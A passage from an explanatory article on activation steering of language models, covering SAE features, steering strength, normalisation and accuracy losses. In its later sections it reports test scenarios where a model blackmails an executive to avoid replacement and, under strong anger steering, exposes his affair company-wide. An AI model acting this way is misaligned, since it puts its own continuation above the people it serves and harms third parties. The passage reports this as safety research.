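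In riceissa's conversation, the model named the bridge in its first reply, before it had written anything that could have prompted it, so the push must have been enough to start the fixation. The same push is applied again at the next token and in the next conversation, whereas a normal model can name the bridge once and move on.

### Why some features change the output and others don't

The chain can fail even when a feature has a convincing label, as Goodfire found. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains many of these failures by distinguishing input features, which mainly reflect what the model has read, from output features, which change what it writes.

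Each feature has a list of the 20 tokens that rank highest when the model's final scoring step is applied directly to the feature's decoder direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. If a feature is active on "hair" and the list contains "hair", the score is high.

The output score requires intervening. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strengthen the feature by ten times the activity of the most active feature in that text. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

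(1 − r/V) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is this value minus the value without steering. It approaches 1 when steering makes one of the listed words almost certain to come next.

Two features of Gemma 2, a family of open Google models, show the difference. A feature at layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. A moderate push had no visible effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a". A strong push made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature, at layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. A suitable push produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and a stronger one made the model repeat "hair".

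The first feature appears to record that the model has just read "primary". Activating it artificially makes the model produce what usually follows that word instead of mentioning the concept. Similarly, activating a feature for "contact" filled the text with "lenses". Features with high scores on both measures also tended to produce words that commonly accompany their top token, so someone who chose these features by label would expect the wrong words.

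Training an SAE doesn't favor output features. The SAE learns to reconstruct activations, which must hold information about earlier words as well as information for predicting the next one. Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features at every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low.

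Selecting features by output score improved steering. Each short text contained, on average, about 0.5 or 0.6 concept words without selection and between 1.1 and 1.4 with the highest-scoring features. Selecting the same number of features at random did not produce a similar gain. This test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether steering promotes the words being counted.

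Their test on AxBench is more independent, because another model did the grading. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the average score after selection was 0.546 out of 2, compared with the 0.191 Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs. But Arad and colleagues got 0.293 without selection, so selection raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 at that layer. At layer 31 the factor was about 1.2. The rest of the roughly threefold improvement comes from other differences between the two studies, such as the sample of instructions.

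The bridge feature changed the output even though it came from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, where this research suggests both scores would probably be low. Both scores depend on a list of words that a direction directly makes more likely, so they may miss features that affect the output mostly through later layers. A low output score is therefore stronger evidence that a feature has little effect on the output when the feature is in a late layer than when it is in a middle one.

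### How a landmark becomes an identity

Claude normally answers questions about its physical form by explaining that it has none. When the bridge feature was amplified, it claimed to be the bridge, which Anthropic called an "identity crisis".

A simple explanation is that the feature supplies a topic, and the request determines the topic's role in the answer. A question about the model's form calls for a first-person description, and a strong push towards the bridge can make the bridge the thing described. Once the model has written "I am the Golden Gate", the most natural continuation is "Bridge", followed by more description from the bridge's point of view. Under this explanation, the model doesn't need a separate representation of itself as a bridge.

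Adding a constant to the steered topic's log-odds has little effect when the answer the model learned in training is nearly certain, and much more when several answers are plausible. Training has probably made "I am Claude" a very strong answer to "who are you?", while a question about what the model imagines it looks like has many plausible answers. This would explain why Golden Gate Claude correctly named itself and its maker in riceissa's conversation but imagined itself as the bridge in Anthropic's example. The same question could also get different answers in different conversations, because a small change in context can change which answer is most likely when the probabilities are close.

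This account is an inference from the model's replies, which alone cannot rule out that steering altered whatever the model uses to represent itself. Recording the activations while the model answers questions about itself, with and without the push, would be a better test.

### Whether steering recreates a natural state

A model steered to write about the bridge may be in a different internal state from a model asked about it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) examines this difference using small language tasks.

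The researchers' prompts contained ten examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a new word. They also made a shuffled version of each prompt, which matched the translations to the wrong words so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They built the steering vector from the outputs of the few attention components that did most to restore the right answer, averaged over 45 correct prompts. They added the vector once, at the last token of a shuffled prompt, whereas Golden Gate Claude received its push throughout the text.

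Researchers compared the lengths of steering vectors that worked with the length of the natural change they were supposed to imitate, which is the difference between the model's activations on the correct and the shuffled prompt at the same place. In Qwen2.5-7B, which had to put verbs into the past tense, the steering vector had a length of 211 and the natural change had a median length of 2.74, so the vector was 77 times as long. In Llama-3.1-8B, which had to translate, the lengths were 20.2 and 0.78, a ratio of 26.

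The table shows how much each intervention changes the log-probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. The effects are scaled so that 1 equals the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations into the last token at the steered layer and every later layer.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full length | 0.54 | 0.82 |
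| Steering vector shortened to the natural length | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Correct prompt's activation copied in at one layer only | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Natural change, lengthened to match the steering vector | 0.61 | −0.10 |
| Average natural change from other prompts, same length | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Another task's steering vector, same length | 0.67 | −0.03 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.18 | −0.32 |

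The push that worked put the model into a state it does not enter when it performs the task normally. If steering worked by putting the model into its natural state at that layer, then copying in the natural activation or using a push of natural length should also have worked, but neither did.

Among vectors of equal length, only the one built for the task helped in Llama, so its direction mattered there. In Qwen, three others worked about as well as the task vector, including the vector for a different task, but a random vector was much weaker.

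Shih and colleagues also tested whether the model quickly turns the push into a state that lasts without the vector. They added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, keeping whatever the layers in between had computed. In all fourteen cases with a clear initial steering effect, across four language tasks, this removed the task-specific effect unless the vector was subtracted late in the network. The effect therefore depended on the vector still being present through most of the layers. Much of the effect survived subtraction only from layers 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama, where unrelated directions also affected the answer.

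In a further test, the researchers assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93 per cent of cases and Llama in 70 per cent. The steering effect did not switch with the labels, as it should have if the vector meant "give the correct answer". In both models, part of the effect continued to favour the same label regardless of what it stood for. This suggests that steering can promote particular words without changing the problem the model is solving, although a push towards a topic may behave differently from one towards a task.

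In the same study, one edit did change the information a model used to compute its answer. The researchers trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down its position after each one. They then altered the activations at one written position without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered position 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent after equivalent random edits. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly. Ordinary steering also reached the desired next position in 64 per cent of cases in the first version, but it changed the model's activations quite differently, with most of its push outside the part that stored the position.

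These experiments show that steering can be effective without recreating a natural state. They cover two settings, chosen because steering worked well there, with a single push at one token. The natural state may be spread over several tokens and layers, in which case copying one activation could not restore it. The experiments also don't show what happens when a push towards a topic continues for a whole conversation.

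There is still reason to doubt that Golden Gate Claude's state was natural, because the tenfold activation, which *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* also reports, was higher than any in the observed sample of text. The replies show that such a push makes the model write about the bridge. Testing whether it also recreates the state in which Claude normally reads or writes about the bridge would require comparing the activations in the two cases, layer by layer.

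## Why only a narrow range of strengths works

The strength commonly reported for Golden Gate Claude, ten times the bridge feature's highest activation, does not work on every model. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to repeat the demonstration on an open model and got gibberish well below that level. Weak steering had no visible effect. At a small range of strengths in between, the model brought up the steered concept and could still write usable text, although many of its answers failed even there.

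### The Eiffel Tower Llama

Louapre, who works at Hugging Face, steered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct towards the Eiffel Tower. He used an SAE for layer 15 of the model's 32 layers because Anthropic had also steered near the middle. Only one of the SAE's features clearly represented the tower, and its highest observed activation was 4.77. He scaled that feature's direction to a length of 1, so the strength α equals the length of the vector he added at every token.

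He then collected answers to 50 prompts at each of a series of strengths between 0 and about 14. Activations in this model get longer from layer to layer. Their typical length is roughly the layer's number, so about 15 at layer 15. The results fall into three ranges:

| α | Multiple of the highest activation | Fraction of the typical activation length | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | below 1 | below 0.33 | like the unsteered model's, with no mention of the tower |
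| 5 to 10 | 1 to 2.1 | 0.33 to 0.67 | mentions of the tower, in less fluent and less responsive text |
| above 10 | above 2.1 | above 0.67 | repetitive gibberish such as "E E E E E" |

The change was abrupt. It came between α = 7 and α = 9, around half the typical activation length.

At strengths above 10, the references to the tower disappeared again, although the gibberish probably still comes from its name. Llama splits "Eiffel" into the tokens "E", "iff" and "el", and in ordinary text about the tower, "iff" follows "E". Steering that makes "E" the most probable token everywhere also makes it the most probable token after another "E", so the model never completes the name.

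No single strength suited every prompt. At α = 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by claiming to be a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When the user asked for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect, except perhaps a slight leaning towards French food and culture, and at 11 the model clearly mentioned the tower. Steering clearly changed the answer to the identity question at a lower strength, which doesn't fit the idea that well-trained answers, such as the model's own name, are harder to steer than answers to open questions, though two prompts are too few to settle the matter.

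### Scoring a steered answer

To choose a strength, Louapre needed a score that falls both when the concept is missing and when the text is bad. He took the one from AxBench, in which the grading model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for each of these:

- concept inclusion (C): how well the answer incorporates the concept
- instruction following (I): how well the answer relates to the request
- fluency (F): how fluent the text is

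The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is 0 if any of them is 0. An ordinary average would favour not steering at all. Unsteered answers score about 0, 2 and 2, which averages 1.33, and no steering strength did better. Their harmonic mean is 0.

The best strength by this measure was α = 8.5, which is 1.8 times the feature's highest activation and 0.57 times the typical activation length. Louapre then used 400 prompts to compare the steered model with an unsteered one instructed to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. The prompted model's overall score averaged 1.67 out of 2, and the steered model's averaged 0.44. The prompted model averaged 1.55 for fluency. The steered model averaged 0.78 for fluency, 1.03 for concept inclusion and 1.35 for instruction following.

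Louapre takes the harmonic mean of each answer's three scores and then averages the results. This gives the reported 0.44, less than half the harmonic mean of the average scores (1.03, 1.35 and 0.78), which is about 1.0. The reported figure is lower because an answer that scores 0 on one measure contributes nothing, however good it is otherwise. Suppose one answer scores 2, 2 and 0 and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Their average scores are 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2, but each answer's own harmonic mean is 0, so the average of those is also 0.

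An average of 0.44 therefore means that, even at the best strength Louapre could find, at least 56 per cent of the steered answers left out the tower, ignored the request or were not fluent. An answer with no zero has a harmonic mean between 1 (for three ones) and 2 (for three twos), so between 22 and 44 per cent of the answers must have had no zeros. Louapre says elsewhere that about 20 per cent of prompts got a zero, but that must refer to one of his improved setups, because it would imply an average harmonic mean of at least 0.8.

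Some steered answers thus worked and others failed completely, rather than most being slightly worse on every count. The very wide spread of Louapre's scores also shows this. It is what one would expect if each prompt has its own workable range, and one fixed strength is too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues had published their benchmark ten months earlier, with results that made Golden Gate Claude look like an exception. They tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For every concept, the steered model answered ten instructions at each of 14 strengths. Five of the instructions served to pick the best strength for that concept, and the answers to the other five supplied the score. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to bring the concept into the response. The average overall scores,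 out of 2, were:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning, best variant | 0.741 |
| One direction trained for both detecting and steering the concept | 0.543 |
| Steering vector from subtraction | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, added | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, clamped | 0.088 |

SAE steering scored less than a fifth as high as prompting, even with a strength chosen separately for each concept. Increasing the strength lowered instruction following for every method. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, matching Louapre's pattern. In the later layers it mostly kept rising, so very strong steering does not always remove the concept from the text.

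Louapre's steered model scored 0.44, against 0.165 in AxBench, but he used a different model, a different judge and a single concept that he picked himself. His prompted model also scored nearly twice as high as AxBench's. Most of the apparent improvement disappears when each steering score is divided by the prompting score from the same study, which gives 26 per cent for Louapre and 18 per cent for AxBench.

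Later work chose better features, which narrowed the gap with prompting but did not close it. Arad and colleagues scored 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9B model, compared with 1.075 for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen almost matched LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original benchmark, also well below prompting. They add that an SAE may not need to be very sparse to steer well.

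### Half an activation's length in other models

One feature in one small model is weak evidence for a general limit, but other researchers have settled on similar strengths. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study of features that make a model broadly harmful, gives strengths as fractions of the typical activation size. The researchers first steered with 1,000 SAE features at a strength of 0.4, which they had found to be a good compromise between interesting behaviour and coherent text. They then tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 on the 40 features with the largest effect, and kept the highest strength at which the incoherence score was no more than 10 per cent.

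The *Neuron Persona Library* started higher, at 1.25 times the typical activation length, and at least 38 per cent of its pushes at that strength produced incoherent text. These projects used different models and kinds of direction and chose their settings by trial, yet the useful strengths are mostly somewhat below the length of the activation.

Larger models have a limit too. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds subtraction vectors at layers 0 to 15 of Qwen3.5-27B, a model more than three times the size of Louapre's. With the vectors at their original length, all 313 responses were coherent, but only one met the criterion for the harmful behaviour the researchers were looking for. At three times that length, 20 per cent of responses were coherent, and at five times, 1.3 per cent. The average coherence score, out of 100, fell to 26 and then to 4. The researchers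 do not claim that any strength is best in general. The effects of adding vectors at sixteen layers accumulate, so these multiples cannot be converted into a fraction of one activation's length.

The strength needed also depends on the length (norm) of the activation vectors. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of verb tense and aspect, found this across models and layers. The natural signal for tense also grew from layer to layer, roughly in line with the activation length.

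### What normalisation does to a strong push

Useful steering strength has a limit somewhere near the activation's own length, partly because each layer works from a normalised copy of each vector in the residual stream. In Llama, normalising divides every number by the vector's overall size, so the copy has the same length however long the original was. The more of the copy the steering vector takes up, the less room is left for the rest of the activation.

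Let x be an activation and p a push at right angles to it, and let r be the length of p divided by the length of x. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of x + p is |x|√(1 + r²). Dividing x + p by this length gives

(1/√(1 + r²)) · x/|x| + (r/√(1 + r²)) · p/|p|

Without a push, the original content x/|x| would enter the copy with a factor of 1. With a push, its share is 1/√(1 + r²), and the share of the push is r/√(1 + r²):

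| Length of push relative to activation (r) | Share of original content | Share of push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 0.57 (Louapre's best strength) | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

The squares of the two shares add up to 1, so the shares themselves do not. At r = 0.5, the push is already a large part of the next layer's input, while the original content has lost only about a tenth of its size. That content includes the user's request, the grammar of the sentence so far and everything else the model needs to predict the next word. At r = 3, the original content shrinks to less than a third of its usual size.

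*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) gives evidence that an activation's direction matters more than its length. In seven language models and four sets of concepts, classifiers recognised a concept almost as well from normalised activations as from the original ones, but did little better than chance from length alone. So the damage should come mainly from the change in direction. A push at right angles to the activation turns it by 27 degrees at r = 0.5, 45 degrees at r = 1 and 72 degrees at r = 3.

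Shrinking the pushed vector back to its old length would not change these angles, and the next layer would receive the same copy. In the same study, turning activations by a large angle while keeping their length fixed could still make the text much less predictable and the model less capable. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports largely unchanged benchmark scores when activations are rotated to angles all the way round a circle. But rotating a vector within one plane changes only the part that lies in that plane, so if this part is small, most of the original content is unchanged.

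The derivation leaves out several effects. The feature direction may not be at right angles to the activation, especially in text that is already about the concept, and part of the push then only lengthens the existing activation. Normalisation also multiplies each number by a learned weight, which can enlarge or shrink the push. Finally, r changes from layer to layer because the residual stream grows. A push of 8.5 is 57 per cent of the typical activation length at layer 15 but about 27 per cent at layer 31.

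The formula also treats all pushes at right angles alike, although some directions do far more harm than others. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a forum post, describes steering a model in a test scenario where it can blackmail an executive. At the highest strength described, a push towards calm removed the blackmail and left most of the text coherent, whereas random directions at the same strength destroyed the output. The author gives the steering effect about an 80 per cent chance of being real and is much less sure how to interpret it. If the result holds, a limit stated purely as a fraction of the activation's length can only be approximate.

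The formula also doesn't explain why the breakdown is so abrupt. In Llama, raising α from 8 to 11 lowers the share of the original content only from 0.88 to 0.81, yet the answer to "Who are you?" went from a coherent joke to gibberish. Something after the normalisation must make the output change suddenly even though the share falls gradually.

### Why the text collapses suddenly

The change is sudden partly because the softmax makes all token probabilities sum to 1, so one token can gain only if others lose. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model in which steering changes each token's score by the steering strength α times m, a fixed amount that is higher for tokens that fit the concept. As α increases, a token gains probability as long as its m is above the average m of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average rises as the favoured tokens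 gain, so more and more tokens fall below it and start to lose probability. Only the tokens with the highest m keep gaining however large α gets.

An example with three possible words shows the effect. Let "money", "fog" and "bridge" start with scores of 4, 1 and 0, and let their values of m be 0, 1 and 2. Their probabilities are then:

| α | money | fog | bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 5% | 2% |
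| 1 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 3 | 11% | 11% | 79% |
| 4 | 2% | 5% | 94% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

"Fog" is also part of the concept, but its probability peaks at α = 2 and then falls as "bridge" becomes more likely. Around the middle of the table, the model could still produce any of several words. At α = 6, it would write "bridge" almost every time, even where the sentence needs a verb.

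Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probability of words outside the concept always peaks at a lower strength than the probability of words that belong to it. They suggest that steering works at strengths where the concept's words have become more likely but a few of them do not yet take almost all the probability. The peaks occur at different strengths in different contexts, which fits Louapre's difficulty finding one setting for all prompts. If "money" started with a score of 8 instead of 4, "bridge" would catch up with it at α = 4 instead of 2.

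Their proofs assume that each word belongs to exactly one concept, that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that no further layers follow the push. The last assumption matters most when the push is applied at a middle layer, as Louapre's was. Neuronpedia's page for his feature lists "lump", "stalk" and "Vintage" among the tokens that its direction promotes most, none of which relates to Paris, so the mentions of the tower must have come mainly from what the later layers computed from the push.

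Normalisation has a similar result in those later layers. As r grows, the original content in the normalised copy shrinks towards zero, so each layer receives nearly the same vector at every token. The model then has little information with which to predict different words in different places. This would produce loops even if the direction did not favour the repeated word.

Another explanation is that later layers cannot handle activations unlike any that occurred in training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) starts from the observation that activations tend to gather near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Adding a fixed vector moves an activation in a straight line, which eventually leads away from that surface. The paper represents this effect with a validity factor between 0 and 1, which falls as the push gets stronger in either direction. It assumes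 this decline rather than deriving it, and it does not specify the shape of the surface.

The manifold account could explain why a push towards calm does less harm than a random push of equal length, since a direction that the model uses in ordinary text may stay closer to the manifold. But unless researchers measure the distance from the manifold separately, they can explain any failure by saying that the push went too far from it.

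### Adding, clamping and steering several features

Louapre tried three ways of getting more out of the workable range. When he clamped the feature at the same strength instead of adding to it, the Eiffel Tower came up more, with no loss of fluency or instruction following. Wu and colleagues had found the reverse in all four of the settings they tested:

| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
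|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Clamping | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.126 | 0.120 |

Clamping did much better in the larger model, where at layer 31 it worked almost as well as adding. Llama 3.1 8B is close to the larger Gemma in size, so part of the disagreement may come from differences between the models.

The way the studies clamp the feature may also be part of the explanation. Clamping a feature to 8.5 has the same effect as adding 8.5 wherever the feature is inactive. The Eiffel Tower feature is active on only 0.007 per cent of ordinary tokens, so the two methods differ almost only in text about the tower, most of which the steered model writes itself. In that text, adding can raise the feature to about 13.3 (8.5 + 4.77), while clamping holds it at 8.5.

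If the encoder supplies the feature's current value, which is never negative, clamping can only weaken the push. In Louapre's test, clamping improved only concept inclusion, even though a weaker push would be expected to help mainly with fluency. He suspects that clamping offsets other features that suppress the concept, but he has not tested this.

Wu and colleagues also found, oddly, that clamping a feature to a small value affected their models in much the same way as clamping it to a large one. Their printed formula leaves out the step in which the encoder replaces negative results with zero. If their code also omits this step, an inactive feature can have a value far below zero, and raising it even to a small target requires a large change to the model's activations. That would explain the result, and it would mean that they tested a different operation from the one used for Golden Gate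 Claude.

For his second change, Louapre lowered the sampling temperature, which makes probable tokens even more likely, and reduced the scores of tokens that the model had already written. Fluency improved without any loss of the concept, but the underlying problem remains because the activations are as far from normal as before. Wu and colleagues decided against penalizing repeated tokens because it does not resemble how people ordinarily use a model. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* also tested another sampling method. The effects were inconsistent, and the study concludes that changing the sampling method alone cannot prevent the breakdown.

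He also steered several features at once. A search turned up 19 features for the tower across seven layers, and he chose eight from layers 11, 15, 19 and 23. Steering two or eight of them was only marginally better than steering one, with slightly higher fluency and instruction following but slightly lower concept inclusion.

Louapre's best guess is that the features are redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 respond to several of the same texts. His search may also have missed the best combination. It tuned as many as eight strengths using a score that takes only five values for any one answer, and the judge sometimes did not count mentions of Paris or a large metal structure as references to the tower.

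### Why Claude tolerated a larger multiple

Louapre notes that Anthropic reported strengths of 5 to 10 times the highest activation. For his feature, that would be an α between 24 and 48, or 1.6 to 3.2 times the typical activation length, but he almost always got gibberish above 20. Yet Golden Gate Claude could hold a conversation at a strength commonly reported as 10 times the highest activation. Louapre could not explain the difference, and nobody has settled the question since.

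Clamping makes a push of that size at most a tenth smaller than adding would, which is too small a difference to be the reason.

The unit is a more likely explanation. In Llama, the Eiffel Tower feature at its highest was about a third as long as a typical activation. If the bridge feature at its highest was only a twentieth as long as a typical activation in Claude, a tenfold push would be half the activation's length, which is the strength Louapre found to be optimal. Such a low figure is conceivable, because just under 300 features were active on an average token in the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained. If 300 features at right angles contributed equally to a vector, each would be 1/√300, or about 6 per cent, of its length. Real features contribute unequally, and a feature at its highest probably contributes well above the average. The estimate therefore shows only that ten times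 the highest activation might have been a moderate push in Claude.

Claude 3 Sonnet may also have been more robust to steering. It was a far more capable model, and in AxBench the 9B model tolerated clamping much better than the 2B one. However, Qwen3.5-27B lost coherence quickly, and later tests showed that Claude's accuracy on questions held only within a moderate range of steering strengths.

The choice of feature could matter as much. Anthropic picked the bridge from millions of candidates, whereas Louapre had one clear candidate at his layer. A direction that overlaps less with unrelated features would do less damage at the same length. Separating these explanations would require comparing the bridge feature's highest activation with the typical length of Claude's activations at that layer, which outsiders cannot do because the model is not open.

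### When a stronger push produces a different behaviour

Steering at the upper end of the range does not always produce gibberish. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 with emotion vectors. To find the vectors, the researchers had the model write short stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who feel that emotion, and recorded its activations as it read the stories back.

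In one test the model plays a company's email assistant. It learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. (The released version rarely does.) Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail. Under strong steering, the model revealed the affair to the entire company and so lost its leverage over the executive.

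As the anger steering grew stronger, blackmail rose and then fell because the model switched to a different harmful act. A chart that counted only blackmail would make the model look safer at the highest strength. The pattern resembles the competition between words, in which "fog" first becomes more likely and then less likely as "bridge" overtakes it, although Anthropic does not offer that explanation and choosing between two plans involves far more than one token. A strength can therefore be too high for the behaviour someone wants even when the model can still act on what it has read.

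Not every change in output at high strength should be interpreted this way. The forum post *Does GPT-2 have a fear direction* looked for the same kind of effect in a much older and smaller model. At a strength of 10, GPT-2 repeated "I was so confused", and at 15 it repeated "I was so angry". The post notes that this technically fits Anthropic's pattern but does not claim it as an example, because GPT-2 falls into loops whenever its activations are unusual. Steering had probably moved the activations into an unfamiliar region, where the model fell back on a common emotional phrase, and slightly stronger steering led to a different phrase.

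## What steering costs in accuracy on unrelated tasks

A fluent answer can still be wrong, as when Golden Gate Claude gave a pelican suspension cables. That mistake was easy to spot, but it is harder to notice whether steering a model towards the bridge also makes it worse at unrelated subjects such as chemistry or law. Finding out requires testing the model on questions with known answers, with and without steering.

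Most researchers measure this loss with MMLU, whose questions have four options each, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The losses they report range from none to about 50 percentage points, and in one case a small model scored no better than guessing.

### A safe range in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), released five months after Golden Gate Claude, was the first systematic test of steering with SAE features. It used 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet from the SAE that had supplied the bridge feature. Most concern social bias and politics, such as ageism, gender roles, abortion and political neutrality, but one is about Asian food and another about American history. The researchers steered the model with each feature at nine steering factors between −20 and 20, and tested it on MMLU and PubMedQA, a test on biomedical research.

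For all 29 features, accuracy on MMLU held up at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. The range was nearly the same for PubMedQA. Anthropic found the agreement between features surprising. This agreement suggests that steering strength affects accuracy more than the feature's subject does. However, if the nine settings between −20 and 20 were evenly spaced, they were five units apart, so features whose limits differ by a few units could look alike.

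Strong steering can make a model do badly on an exam, even when it knows the answers, because it stops responding to the questions. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) gives an example in which a user asked Claude to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and", while the researchers strengthened a feature for awareness of gender bias. At a steering factor of 0, the model offered six endings, some with "she" and one with "he". At 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a note about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and wrote about women in elementary teaching.

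Anthropic estimated accuracy by sampling ten answers to every question, and warns that this makes the results noisy. If the model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, its score on ten samples has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. Averaging over 100 such questions reduces the error to about 1.6 points, and averaging over 1,000 reduces it to 0.5. Noise of this size could hide a small loss inside the range from −5 to 5, but it can't explain the steep drop outside.

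### Off-target effects inside the safe range

Answers can change a lot while MMLU accuracy stays level. Anthropic also tested steering on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and on multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration, keeping the steering factor between −5 and 5. Raising the gender-bias feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent, but also the age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, as expected from its label. It also raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, whereas a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised them by only 3.9 per cent.

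Prompts had similar off-target effects. Durmus describes telling the model to hold a particular view on abortion and then asking about immigration. The model chose anti-immigration answers 16 per cent of the time when the prompt generally supported abortion rights and 51 per cent of the time when it generally opposed abortion, a larger change than the anti-abortion feature produced. Opinions on the two subjects probably go together in the text the model learned from, so changing one also changes the other, whether by steering or by prompting. That explanation works less well for gender and age bias.

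Strengthening a feature for considering multiple perspectives lowered the overall BBQ bias score by about 3 per cent with no loss of accuracy on the same questions. Steering with a neutrality feature also reduced bias but slightly lowered accuracy.

### Auto Steer against a plain request

Users can tell from Anthropic's safe range which steering strengths to avoid, but not whether an off-the-shelf tool stays inside such a range. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested one such tool, Goodfire's Auto Steer. It takes a request in ordinary language, such as "be funny", and generates examples that do and don't show the behaviour. It then picks a short list of SAE features to change, choosing those that best distinguish the two sets, and calculates a value for each.

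Sprejer and colleagues wrote 14 such requests. Some asked for harmless behaviour, such as being concise, humorous or empathetic, and others for behaviour more relevant to safety, such as being persuasive or misleading. They drew three questions at random from each MMLU subject, 171 in all, and put them to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models had to reason in writing before choosing an option, and GPT-4o-mini rated that reasoning from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

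They compared Auto Steer with simply putting the request in the prompt, with doing both, and with a control that had neither:

| Model and method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, control | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| 70B, control | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
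| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

The smaller model was about 20 points less accurate with Auto Steer than with prompting, and the larger one was about 13 points less accurate. Coherence fell by more than half in the smaller model and by about a fifth in the larger one, where most answers remained readable.

The averages hide large differences between behaviours. When Sprejer and colleagues steered the 8B model to be educational and accessible, its accuracy was 24.7 per cent, about the same as guessing, and its coherence was 1.7. Steering for humour gave 32.2 per cent accuracy and a coherence of 1.4, and steering for emotional answers gave 33.3 per cent and 1.8. Accuracy stayed at about 61 per cent when the model was steered to be concise, diplomatic or persuasive. The 70B model was least accurate when steered to give motivational answers, at 36.3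 per cent.

With 171 questions, each of these percentages has a standard error of three or four points, so the gap between "educational" and "concise" is far too large to be due to chance. The behaviours that reduced accuracy most were generally ones that exam answers rarely show. An answer to a physics question is already fairly professional and analytical, but it is rarely funny, so Auto Steer had to change it more to add humour.

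### How much of the loss comes from the push

Prompting models for the same 14 behaviours did not lower their accuracy, and the prompted models scored slightly higher than the control. Sprejer and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that trying to be funny, for example, makes a model worse at physics whether it is steered or prompted.

For the 70B model, this comparison is weaker than it seems, because the prompt raised its behaviour rating only from 3.09 to 3.11, while Auto Steer raised it to 3.57. A prompt with so little effect on behaviour should barely reduce accuracy, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy would have fallen if prompting had changed behaviour as much as Auto Steer did. The 8B model did respond to the prompt, but its rating rose by 0.20, compared with 0.56 for Auto Steer.

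Using both methods on the 8B model is a better test of whether the behaviour itself causes the errors. The combination gave the strongest behaviour of all, 3.86, yet accuracy was 6.6 points higher than with Auto Steer alone. If the behaviour caused the errors, accuracy should have been lower. The push to the activations therefore seems to be the main cause, although it is unclear why adding a request to the prompt should undo some of the damage.

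A second problem is what the accuracy score measures. The model had to put its chosen option in an answer tag, and Sprejer and colleagues counted a response without a valid tag as wrong. Suppose a share u of the steered responses had no valid tag and the rest were as accurate as the prompted ones. Steered accuracy would then be

(1 − u) × prompted accuracy

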